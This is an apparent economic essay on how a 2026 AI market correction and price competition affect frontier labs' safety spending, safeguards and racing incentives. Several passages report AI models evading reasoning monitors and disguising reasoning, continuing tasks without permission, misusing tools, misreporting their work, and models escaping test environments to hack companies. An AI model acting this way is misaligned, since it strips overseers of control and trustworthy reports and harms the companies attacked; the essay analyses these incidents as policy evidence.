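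Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something harmful. The most worrying result is that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this check in some tests. OpenAI had already said in September that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to disguise its reasoning. The company knew about the problem both times and released the models with additional safeguards. Extra testing time improves safety only if the company is willing to hold back a model because of the results.

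OpenAI also edited the system card on launch day, softening its wording on AI self-improvement. This suggests that staff were still working on the document at the last minute, which is common in any company. A report in 2025 described how many days testers had, but no similar report seems to have come out for GPT-6.2. OpenAI had a reason to hurry the release and was able to, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

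California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development first. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the claims, which concern the attack on Hugging Face in July, before the correction and before GPT-6.2. But they point to another danger of hurrying, which is that a developer can spend months testing a model and still cause harm if it builds the test environment too quickly.

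The same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get access to some of OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Their work could eventually show outsiders whether OpenAI gives its own researchers enough time, but it had only begun when GPT-6.2 came out.

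### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had shown in September that it could decline to sell a finished model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but shelved the model after internal tests. In those tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

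Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, but a persistent model is more likely to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, so by holding it back, OpenAI gave up a quality that customers would have paid for, at least until it could get the same persistence more safely.

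GPT-6.2 arrived two to seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on which date in October OpenAI had in mind. If Astra would have raised revenue by 10%, withholding it cost OpenAI roughly $200 million to $700 million in sales. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Withholding Astra probably also protected some revenue, since businesses might have stopped using an agent that exceeded its authority and gave false reports.

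OpenAI made the decision before the worst of the correction, while it was under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. The decision is good evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that it would do so when short of cash. Anthropic postponed its next model in late November, during the correction, but it had just raised a record sum.

More often, companies have restricted a powerful model to selected customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber at first to chosen security companies and other defenders, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Selling it to everyone could have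 brought in more revenue but would also have given criminals a tool for breaking into computers.

Releasing a model only to selected customers costs a developer less than withholding it, since those customers still pay and may pay a high price. The developer loses least when computing power is scarce, because it can run other models on the chips that would have served the wider public. A developer with idle chips would lose more from the same restriction, and so would have a stronger reason to sell to more customers.

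## Price competition and the cost of safeguards

A developer with idle chips can also try to fill them by charging less, and its rivals will probably respond. Suppose two developers sell models that customers find about equally good. Each spends $5 to serve a million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by) and charges $10. If one drops its price to $9.90, it takes many of the other's customers, so the other does better to charge $9.80 than to lose them. The cuts can continue until the price is close to $5, where revenue from an extra customer barely exceeds the cost of serving them.

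A shortage of computing power keeps developers from undercutting each other on price, because a developer whose chips are all busy couldn't serve the customers it won. Once competing developers have chips to spare, the price can fall far below what they need to earn back their spending on data centers and training. The gap between price and serving cost also pays for safeguards, the measures that run with a deployed model, such as misuse classifiers, monitoring and customer checks.

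### The telecommunications bust

The American telecommunications industry is an example of how far prices can fall. In the five years after Congress opened their markets to more competition in 1996, telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, and laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Many believed a claim, popular at the carrier WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the rate they found.

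Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its owner had planned. By most estimates, carriers were using less than 5% of their fibre in 2001. The price of leasing a line between New York and London fell by roughly 90% in about two years, and American carriers cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. Dozens went bankrupt, including Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. WorldCom's bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. Overbuilding doesn't explain every failure, since the collapse of internet start-ups had removed some customers and WorldCom had fraudulently hidden billions of dollars in costs.

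The bankruptcies did little to ease the downward pressure on prices because the fibre stayed in the ground. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost to build. An owner who pays so little can make money at prices that bankrupted the previous owner.

The evidence on service quality is thin. Customers suffered most when a carrier shut down. NorthPoint, which provided about 100,000 fast internet connections, switched off its network in March 2001 with only days of warning. WorldCom kept its network running throughout its bankruptcy, and there seems to be no good evidence that the surviving long-distance networks became less reliable as prices fell. Customers notice a dead line immediately, so carriers had a strong reason to keep paying for maintenance. But if an AI developer switched off a classifier that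 detects people building weapons, its customers would probably notice nothing except, perhaps, fewer refusals.

A glut of chips would probably be less extreme than the glut of fibre. Sending more data through a working fibre costs almost nothing, whereas every token uses electricity and time on a chip. Chips also lose most of their value within several years, while fibre lasts for decades, so spare computing capacity would shrink sooner once companies stopped adding to it. Andy DeVries of CreditSights expects an oversupply of data centers, but he said in a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint that computing providers could protect their prices by building more slowly, at the expense of chip makers.

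### AI prices in 2025 and 2026

AI prices fell sharply before any such glut arrived. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), for $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. That June, OpenAI cut the price of its newer o3 by 80%, and in November Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of the previous Opus.

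The two American companies cut prices again in the second half of 2026. The table takes its price history from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | From $6 to $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | From $30 to $20, for three months |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $10 |
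| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, successor to GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, successor to Opus 5 | From $25 to $20 |

Some of the cuts were larger than output prices suggest. A coding agent rereads the stored conversation at every step, and Woolf finds that this makes up most of the cost of running one. Anthropic charged much less for rereading with Opus 5.5, so Woolf puts the total saving over Opus 5 at 40 to 60%. Some of OpenAI's cuts, however, only reversed an earlier increase. OpenAI charged $10 for output from GPT-5 in August 2025 and later $30 for GPT-5.5, then returned to $10 with GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-5.

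Customers' bills did not fall when token prices did. At Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many different models, the average token cost 57% less in October than in April, but total spending rose. In July, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* that the cost of completing a task was increasing as developers moved customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing.

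Cheap open-weight models were probably one reason for the cuts. DeepSeek had launched V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.28 per million output tokens. According to Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, DoorDash and Airbnb had begun using Chinese models, and even after the July cut, Luna cost almost twice as much per task as V4 Flash for about the same performance.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other. Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* relays a June report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to lower its prices. After the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, Nolan (2026) asked in *What AI slowdown?* whether this was a race to the bottom.

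But lower prices can also come from lower costs. OpenAI attributed part of the July cuts to efficiency gains, some of which came from GPT-5.6's improvements to the company's code. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less compute than Opus 5. Efficiency is unlikely to explain all of Luna's 80% price cut, since OpenAI had launched the same model only 34 days earlier. Unless serving costs had also fallen by 80% in that time, OpenAI either had been earning a large margin on Luna or was now accepting a much smaller one, perhaps even a loss.

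Anthropic's accounts look more like those of a company with falling costs. The Indian Express reports that its computing and infrastructure costs dropped from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Most of the cuts came after that, but the company still made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter. In late 2026, AI companies also said that demand for computing power far exceeded supply. A full price war, in which developers with idle chips sell at close to cost, had therefore probably not begun.

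### What happens to the margin

Only some safety costs depend on how much people use a model. A developer's profit from a model is roughly

*N × (1 − d) × (p − c − s) − F.*

N is the number of tokens, in millions, that customers would buy if the developer imposed no restrictions, and d is the share of that use the developer loses through refusals and identity checks. For each million tokens, p is the price, c is the serving cost and s is the cost of safeguards that run on every request, such as classifiers and monitoring. F is the cost of evaluations and alignment research, which the developer pays once, however many people use the model.

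If a developer charges $10 and spends $5 on serving and $0.50 on safeguards, the safeguards take 10% of the $5 left after serving costs. If competition pushes the price down to $6 and nothing else changes, only $1 is left and safeguards take half of it. Switching them off would raise the developer's profit on each token by 11% at the higher price, but would double it at the lower one.

| Price | Serving cost | Safeguards | Share of margin taken by safeguards |
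|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $0.50 | 10% |
| $6 | $5 | $0.50 | 50% |
| $6 | $3 | $0.50 | 17% |
| $6 | $5 | $0.05 | 5% |

In the third row, the price has fallen because the model costs less to run, and the developer can still afford safeguards even though they have not become cheaper. A low price is therefore a poor sign of pressure on safeguards unless serving costs are also known. In the last row, the developer has found safeguards that cost a tenth as much, so it can afford them even in a price war.

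Evaluations and alignment research cost the same after a price cut, but the developer has less profit to pay for them. Its profit after safeguards falls from $4.50 to $0.50 per million tokens, so it would have to sell nine times as many tokens to pay for them.

Losing customers, by contrast, costs a developer less profit when prices fall. If refusals reduce its sales by 5%, it gives up 22.5 cents of profit for every million tokens it could have sold at $10, but only 2.5 cents at $6. This opportunity-cost effect should make a developer more willing to turn away a suspicious customer. The effect is weaker if investors judge the developer by revenue or market share, since it still loses 5% of its sales.

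Who pays for safeguards depends on whether rivals have them too. If every seller spent $0.50 per million tokens on safeguards, competition would push the price down to about $5.50, and customers would bear the cost. If one seller offered an equally good model without safeguards, the price could fall to $5, and a developer that kept its safeguards would lose $0.50 per million tokens. A company that rents out an open-weight model can be that seller, since it can run the model without a misuse classifier, and it also hasn't paid to train the model.

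Safeguards would also become cheaper in a glut, because most of the $0.50 is time on chips that might otherwise sit idle.

### Running costs of classifiers and monitoring

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first misuse classifiers increased compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the example above, the added compute would cost about $1.19 per million tokens, more than the whole margin at a price of $6. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs limited where the company could use the system.

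A cheaper system gives most conversations only a quick check. While Claude writes an answer, a probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity) checks for signs of harm. The probe adds almost no computation, because Claude has to compute that activity anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and the answer together.

On Claude Opus 4.0, the new system would add about 1% to compute costs. Over a month of traffic on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It was also harder to defeat, as testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the old system's rate.

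Anthropic's 1% figure for classifier overhead may be too low for newer models. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.0 and $20 for Opus 5.5. If the cost of serving the model fell in proportion to the price and the classifiers' cost stayed the same, the overhead would be almost 4%. Developers also give classifiers more material to check as their models take on longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on its recent models cover files, search results and memory as well as the user's message.

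Google DeepMind found a similar saving. It used probes to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for hacking, and sent only the uncertain cases to a second model. *Exstill* (2026) reports that this combination worked better than having the second model check everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

OpenAI's published figures are much higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning, in which one model reasons about whether another's output breaks the rules, used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's training monitors at roughly 20%.

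OpenAI then extended a similar system to customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. If that cost were also 20%, it would come to $1 per million tokens in the example and use up the entire margin at a price of $6.

These figures cover different safeguards, so they don't show that Anthropic is more efficient than OpenAI. Anthropic's 1% covers catching requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI's monitors check an agent's long series of actions for data theft or broken limits. Engineers have made the older kind of safeguard very cheap, but more capable models need new kinds, and nobody outside the companies knows how quickly those will become cheaper.

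The improvement in Anthropic's classifiers suggests that cost pressure does not always weaken safety. The first system was expensive, so the company had a reason to look for a cheaper one, and the one it found also worked better. But Anthropic was growing quickly at the time and could pay researchers to look, whereas a developer short of cash might switch the safeguard off.

### Customers lost to safeguards

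A classifier that costs little to run can still drive away many customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, this safety margin was much wider than in any earlier launch. The company had said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to an older model. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that users complained within hours, among them the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

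Anthropic accepted these refusals partly to save time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a very broad classifier let the company give people access to the model while it worked on a more precise one. A developer in a hurry can therefore annoy some customers instead of delaying the launch for everyone. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5.

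With Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model instead of turning the customer away. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) adds that the company planned to give verified security professionals broader access. Such an identity check keeps some customers who would otherwise leave, but those who have access to a cheaper model may not bother to apply.

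Data retention is the clearest case of a competitor making a safeguard more expensive. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would keep customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days. Skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking one request at a time can miss them. Many regulated companies wanted the developer to delete everything immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged its rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

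Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August. Mowshowitz mentions the retention rule among Anthropic's troubles in the third quarter, when its growth slowed.

Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September and began rolling it out in November. Business customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data there for signs of an attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer if it finds any. Only the customer can read the conversations and decide what to do.

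This should work well against someone using a stolen password, since the customer also wants to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer were planning an attack, and Anthropic may find it harder to connect suspicious activity at several companies. Competition therefore weakened the safeguard but did not eliminate it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a system that would hide customers' prompts even from OpenAI while its models processed them.

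### Whether customers pay for safety

If business customers prefer safe models, safeguards could pay for themselves. Anthropic makes this claim in its prospectus, and Amodei made it earlier in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), where he says that companies want models they can easily control and understand. He runs a company that sells such models, so evidence from buyers would be more convincing.

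Some demand for safeguards comes from large banks. Eight members of an association of major financial firms spent months working out with Anthropic what they would need before they could use its best models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) quotes the association's president, Scott DePasquale, on their conditions, which covered who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Customers generally accepted that somebody had to review their use, but they objected to Anthropic's staff doing it. These buyers cared mainly about safeguards that protect their own data, and they are a self-selected group of large companies.

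Prices are weaker evidence. In July 2026, Claude was the leading choice of businesses and software developers although it cost more than many alternatives, but customers may have been paying extra for its skill at programming rather than for safety. Skill seems to have mattered more, since Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter when its models fell behind OpenAI's, even though its reputation for safety was no weaker than before. DoorDash and Airbnb were also willing to use Chinese models for at least some of their work.

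Customers have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect them than for safeguards that protect other people. For example, Opus 5.5 has a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, which could stop the agent from deleting a customer's files. A developer might keep refusing to help strangers make viruses in order to protect its reputation, but it would have trouble charging a bank for that safeguard, and a price war would leave it less money to pay for it.

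## Whether less money slows the race at the frontier

Price cuts leave a developer with less profit from each customer, and falling valuations make new capital more expensive. Either could force it to shrink or postpone its next training run. If every developer did this, safety researchers would have more time to prepare for each new model, even on an unchanged budget. How much time they gained would depend on how closely progress follows spending, and on whether having less money also made developers less eager to win the race.

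### From investment to capability

Developers use investment to buy chips and train larger models on them. Researchers also find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. Forecasters combine the two into "effective compute", the amount of computing it would take to build the same model with older methods.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If a shortage of money cuts the growth of training compute to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold. Capability gains would then slow by only about a third, because each doubling of effective compute tends to bring a similar gain in capability. A 15-fold increase is 3.9 doublings, and a sixfold increase is 2.6.

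| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Doublings a year | Pace compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.9 | 100% |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 2.6 | 66% |
| 2× | 2× | 4× | 2.0 | 51% |
| None | 2× | 2× | 1.0 | 26% |

In the last two rows, algorithms also improve more slowly. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. A lab with fewer chips can therefore test less, and it can also run fewer AI systems that do research. Even so, progress would continue at a quarter of its old pace if compute stopped growing.

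Any effect would also be delayed. In an exchange with a reader about a possible AI crash, Todd said past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so if companies cut their capital spending today, progress might not slow for a couple of years. The reader had argued that AI depends on investment far more than most technologies do. A crash would hardly have slowed the iPhone, for instance, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. Todd agreed that a lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought share prices could crash without investment falling much, since the largest data center builders earn steady revenue from other businesses. He found this less likely than he once had, because those companies now borrow more and spend a larger share of their revenue on data centers.

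In the autumn of 2026, spending plans had not fallen with share prices, and developers book much of their computing capacity a year or more ahead. The correction was therefore unlikely to slow the growth of compute before 2028, unless a developer failed to pay for what it had ordered.

Until then, how developers divide the chips they have matters more. If a developer's total compute only doubles in a year, but it raises the share used for training from a quarter to a half, its training compute still grows fourfold. It can double that share only once or twice before it runs out of chips to move. Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of India's central bank, expects the opposite shift. He argues in Mint that if politicians restrict new data centers, computing power will become scarce, and investors will force developers to use less of it for new models and more for paying customers.

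Rajan is describing a shortage of chips. If weak demand left chips idle instead, a developer could use them to develop its next model faster for a year or two, until the chips aged and it could not afford to replace them.

### How much safety a slower pace buys

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. In its model, catastrophe can result from having a dangerous AI or from training a stronger one. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Quadrupling the compute used for capability research only doubles its pace.

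In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and labs use half of it for capability research and 5% for safety. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%. The table shows what his equations give if compute grows more slowly and everything else stays the same, and if the labs also move half of their safety compute to serving customers.

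| Growth of compute | Length of the period | Risk with 5% of compute on safety | Risk with 2.5% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 75% | 82% |
| Doubles every year | 22 months | 71% | 79% |
| Stops | 32 months | 63% | 75% |

Halting the growth of compute completely would lower the risk by 12 percentage points, but halving the safety share would cancel that entire reduction. Slower progress also exposes the world to each dangerous model for more months before researchers make it safe, which offsets part of the benefit.

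None of these percentages is a forecast. The comparison also favours the bust, because safety research in Gan's equations depends on its share of compute, not the amount. If researchers learn less when the amount stops growing, slower progress would improve safety less than the table shows.

### Racing to the precipice

The analysis so far has held the labs' choices fixed, but a developer with less at stake might choose to be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ (mu), then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

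A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

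*s = μ / (e × n),*

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With four teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

A bust might shrink the prize for winning. The model has no separate term for the prize, so the effect depends on what else loses value. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, so *e* is 0.5. If the bust halves the extra reward for being first, its own success is worth 75 to the team, *e* falls to a third, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 25%. If the bust halves all the values instead, *e* stays at 0.5 and the teams take the same risks as before.

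Money is also only one source of hostility between the labs. Rajan suggests that each lab's leaders believe only they can be trusted with very powerful AI. A fall in share prices would not change that belief.

A bust might also remove a team. Going from four teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution. If μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

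The danger grows when teams are closer in capability. Lowering μ from 1 to 0.5 in the four-team example narrows the differences in capability, so skimping on safety decides the race more often, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues find that a lower μ increases the risk regardless of what the teams know about each other.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win only by going below 0.2, where its expected payoff is at most 0.2. The second team also gets 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to try. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by *e* and still win, which means that halving the lead halves that level.

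The effect of a bust therefore depends on its cause. A technical slowdown lets followers catch up, while a capital shortage that hits one developer harder than another widens the gap between them. OpenAI's trouble raising money while Anthropic raised a record sum could have had this second effect, which in this model would let the leader be more careful. A shortage that hit both equally would not have widened the gap.

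In this model, safety can set a team back in the race but requires no money. A team with no money can therefore be as careful as a rich one, so the model leaves out the financing effect.

### When developers have less to spend

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) later added a budget, which developers spend on compute that they divide between performance and safety. When compute becomes more expensive, they buy less for both. Whether this makes disaster less likely depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

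Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and a shortage makes a developer halve the compute for both. If doubling a system's performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster to a quarter, the cutback raises those odds by 41%, because the weaker system needs much less safety work. If doubling performance lowers the odds by only 29%, the cutback lowers them by 16%, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system.

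Frontier AI might resemble the first case if danger rises steeply with capability, as many safety researchers fear. But a developer that runs short of money keeps the models it has already trained, so it can lose safety work without its models becoming less capable. Compute may also get cheaper in a bust if the data centers already on order exceed demand.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at what happens when only one developer's compute gets cheaper. A huge advantage makes the race safe because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about rivals, but a small one can make it more dangerous, even if that developer is somewhat more careful than the others. A correction that left most of the money with a cautious company would therefore not necessarily help.

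Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how many firms are racing. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may make a race between a few firms safer, because the firms can pay for both safety and speed. Extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous. A bust would therefore delay AGI regardless of how many firms are racing, but it could make a race among three or four firms more dangerous.

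In the crowded case, firms keep racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Each firm reasons that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, that developers race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. If this is right, lower expected profits alone would not persuade anyone to stop.

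### Smaller profits and dearer capital

A fall in profits can leave a firm's incentive to advance its technology unchanged. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that earn more as their technology improves, while each improvement raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profit exceeds the risk. For example, it keeps advancing if another year of progress would raise profits by 10% and carries a 5% risk of disaster. If a bust halves the firm's current and future profits, progress still raises them by 10%, so the firm still advances.

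A smaller market can even make firms go further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers a firm's costs. Firms in a large market have comfortable margins, so another cost reduction adds little in percentage terms and they stop early. With the numbers in that example, firms in a market one fifth smaller go more than a third further before stopping. The example fits a price war, where cheaper models help firms survive. In a technical slowdown, firms would stop sooner because each step would add less to their profits.

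Gan measures how much of the labs' haste comes from competition. At the pace the three labs in his model choose, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard of catastrophe by 0.083, but they still refuse it. The labs are impatient for profits and each bears only a third of the harm, but these two factors would justify refusing the delay only if it lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less, and the rest of their haste comes from competition for commercial leadership.

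In the formula for the cost of delay, L represents this contest. L stays high after a year of poor sales if everyone still expects the winner to take most of a huge market. Rajan thinks that expectation is mistaken, because different labs keep taking the lead and labs can hire each other's staff. If investors came to agree with him, the race would probably slow more than it would after a few bad quarters.

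More expensive capital would have the opposite effect. Gan assumes that labs discount future profits by 0.25% a month. If investors demanded 1%, later profits would be worth less, and the 0.0075 would rise to 0.03. The labs in his model would want to go faster, provided they could still pay for the chips.

### The AI winters

AI research has lost its funding twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and the council stopped supporting it at most universities. The American defence research agency, DARPA, had funded AI laboratories with few conditions, but during the 1970s it moved money to projects with a direct military use.

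Money returned in the early 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by specialists. Many ran on expensive computers designed for AI software. By 1987 cheaper desktop computers could do the same work, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. Companies also found that expert systems were hard to keep up to date. DARPA cut its AI spending again around the same time.

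In the earlier AI winters, laboratories shrank and some researchers relabelled their work to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", but research continued. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks. By 1989, as the second winter set in, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had used it to build a network that read handwritten digits. This work needed only modest computers, which kept getting cheaper because banks, offices and households were buying them. A frontier model today needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, and AI companies are the main buyers of those chips. A long bust would therefore hold back the largest models more than the earlier winters did, while researchers with small budgets would keep improving algorithms.

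The AI winters are no guide to what happens to safety budgets, because hardly anyone was paid to prevent AI catastrophes in 1973 or 1987, and the systems were too weak to need it. Both winters also followed technical disappointment, whereas in 2026 investors lost confidence while the technology was still improving quickly. A loss of funding would therefore leave behind far more dangerous models than it did in the 1980s.

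### The training pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down in 2026, but the timing suggests that money was not the cause. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and that Anthropic paused some of its own that summer. AI shares did not start to fall until October. The pauses came just after a series of break-ins by AI models, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists others. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

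Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. A company that slows down after an embarrassment can speed up again once the public loses interest.

Anthropic announced its next delay during the correction. On 30 November Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model gets its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he did not cite any incident as the reason and said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to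 a higher standard of safety". He promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half its lead. In the first row of the compute example, effective compute grows by about 37% in six weeks. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate a developer would fall behind by 1.6 points in six weeks.

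The real loss should be smaller. Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also said it won't use a new model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. If AI systems account for much of the recent speedup, as METR guessed, this restraint could matter too, although two weeks is short.

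Lack of money did not force Anthropic to delay training, since it had completed its record share sale less than two weeks before. It also moved engineers into safety work and, according to UA.News, fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. None of these steps saves money. OpenAI, which needed cash more, responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass people, rather than by delaying training.

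Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to it. Gan finds that they only partly match the slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Under such a rule, the labs in his model would take 69 months over a period they otherwise rush through in 18, so six weeks at one company is very little by comparison.

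### A strategic retreat?

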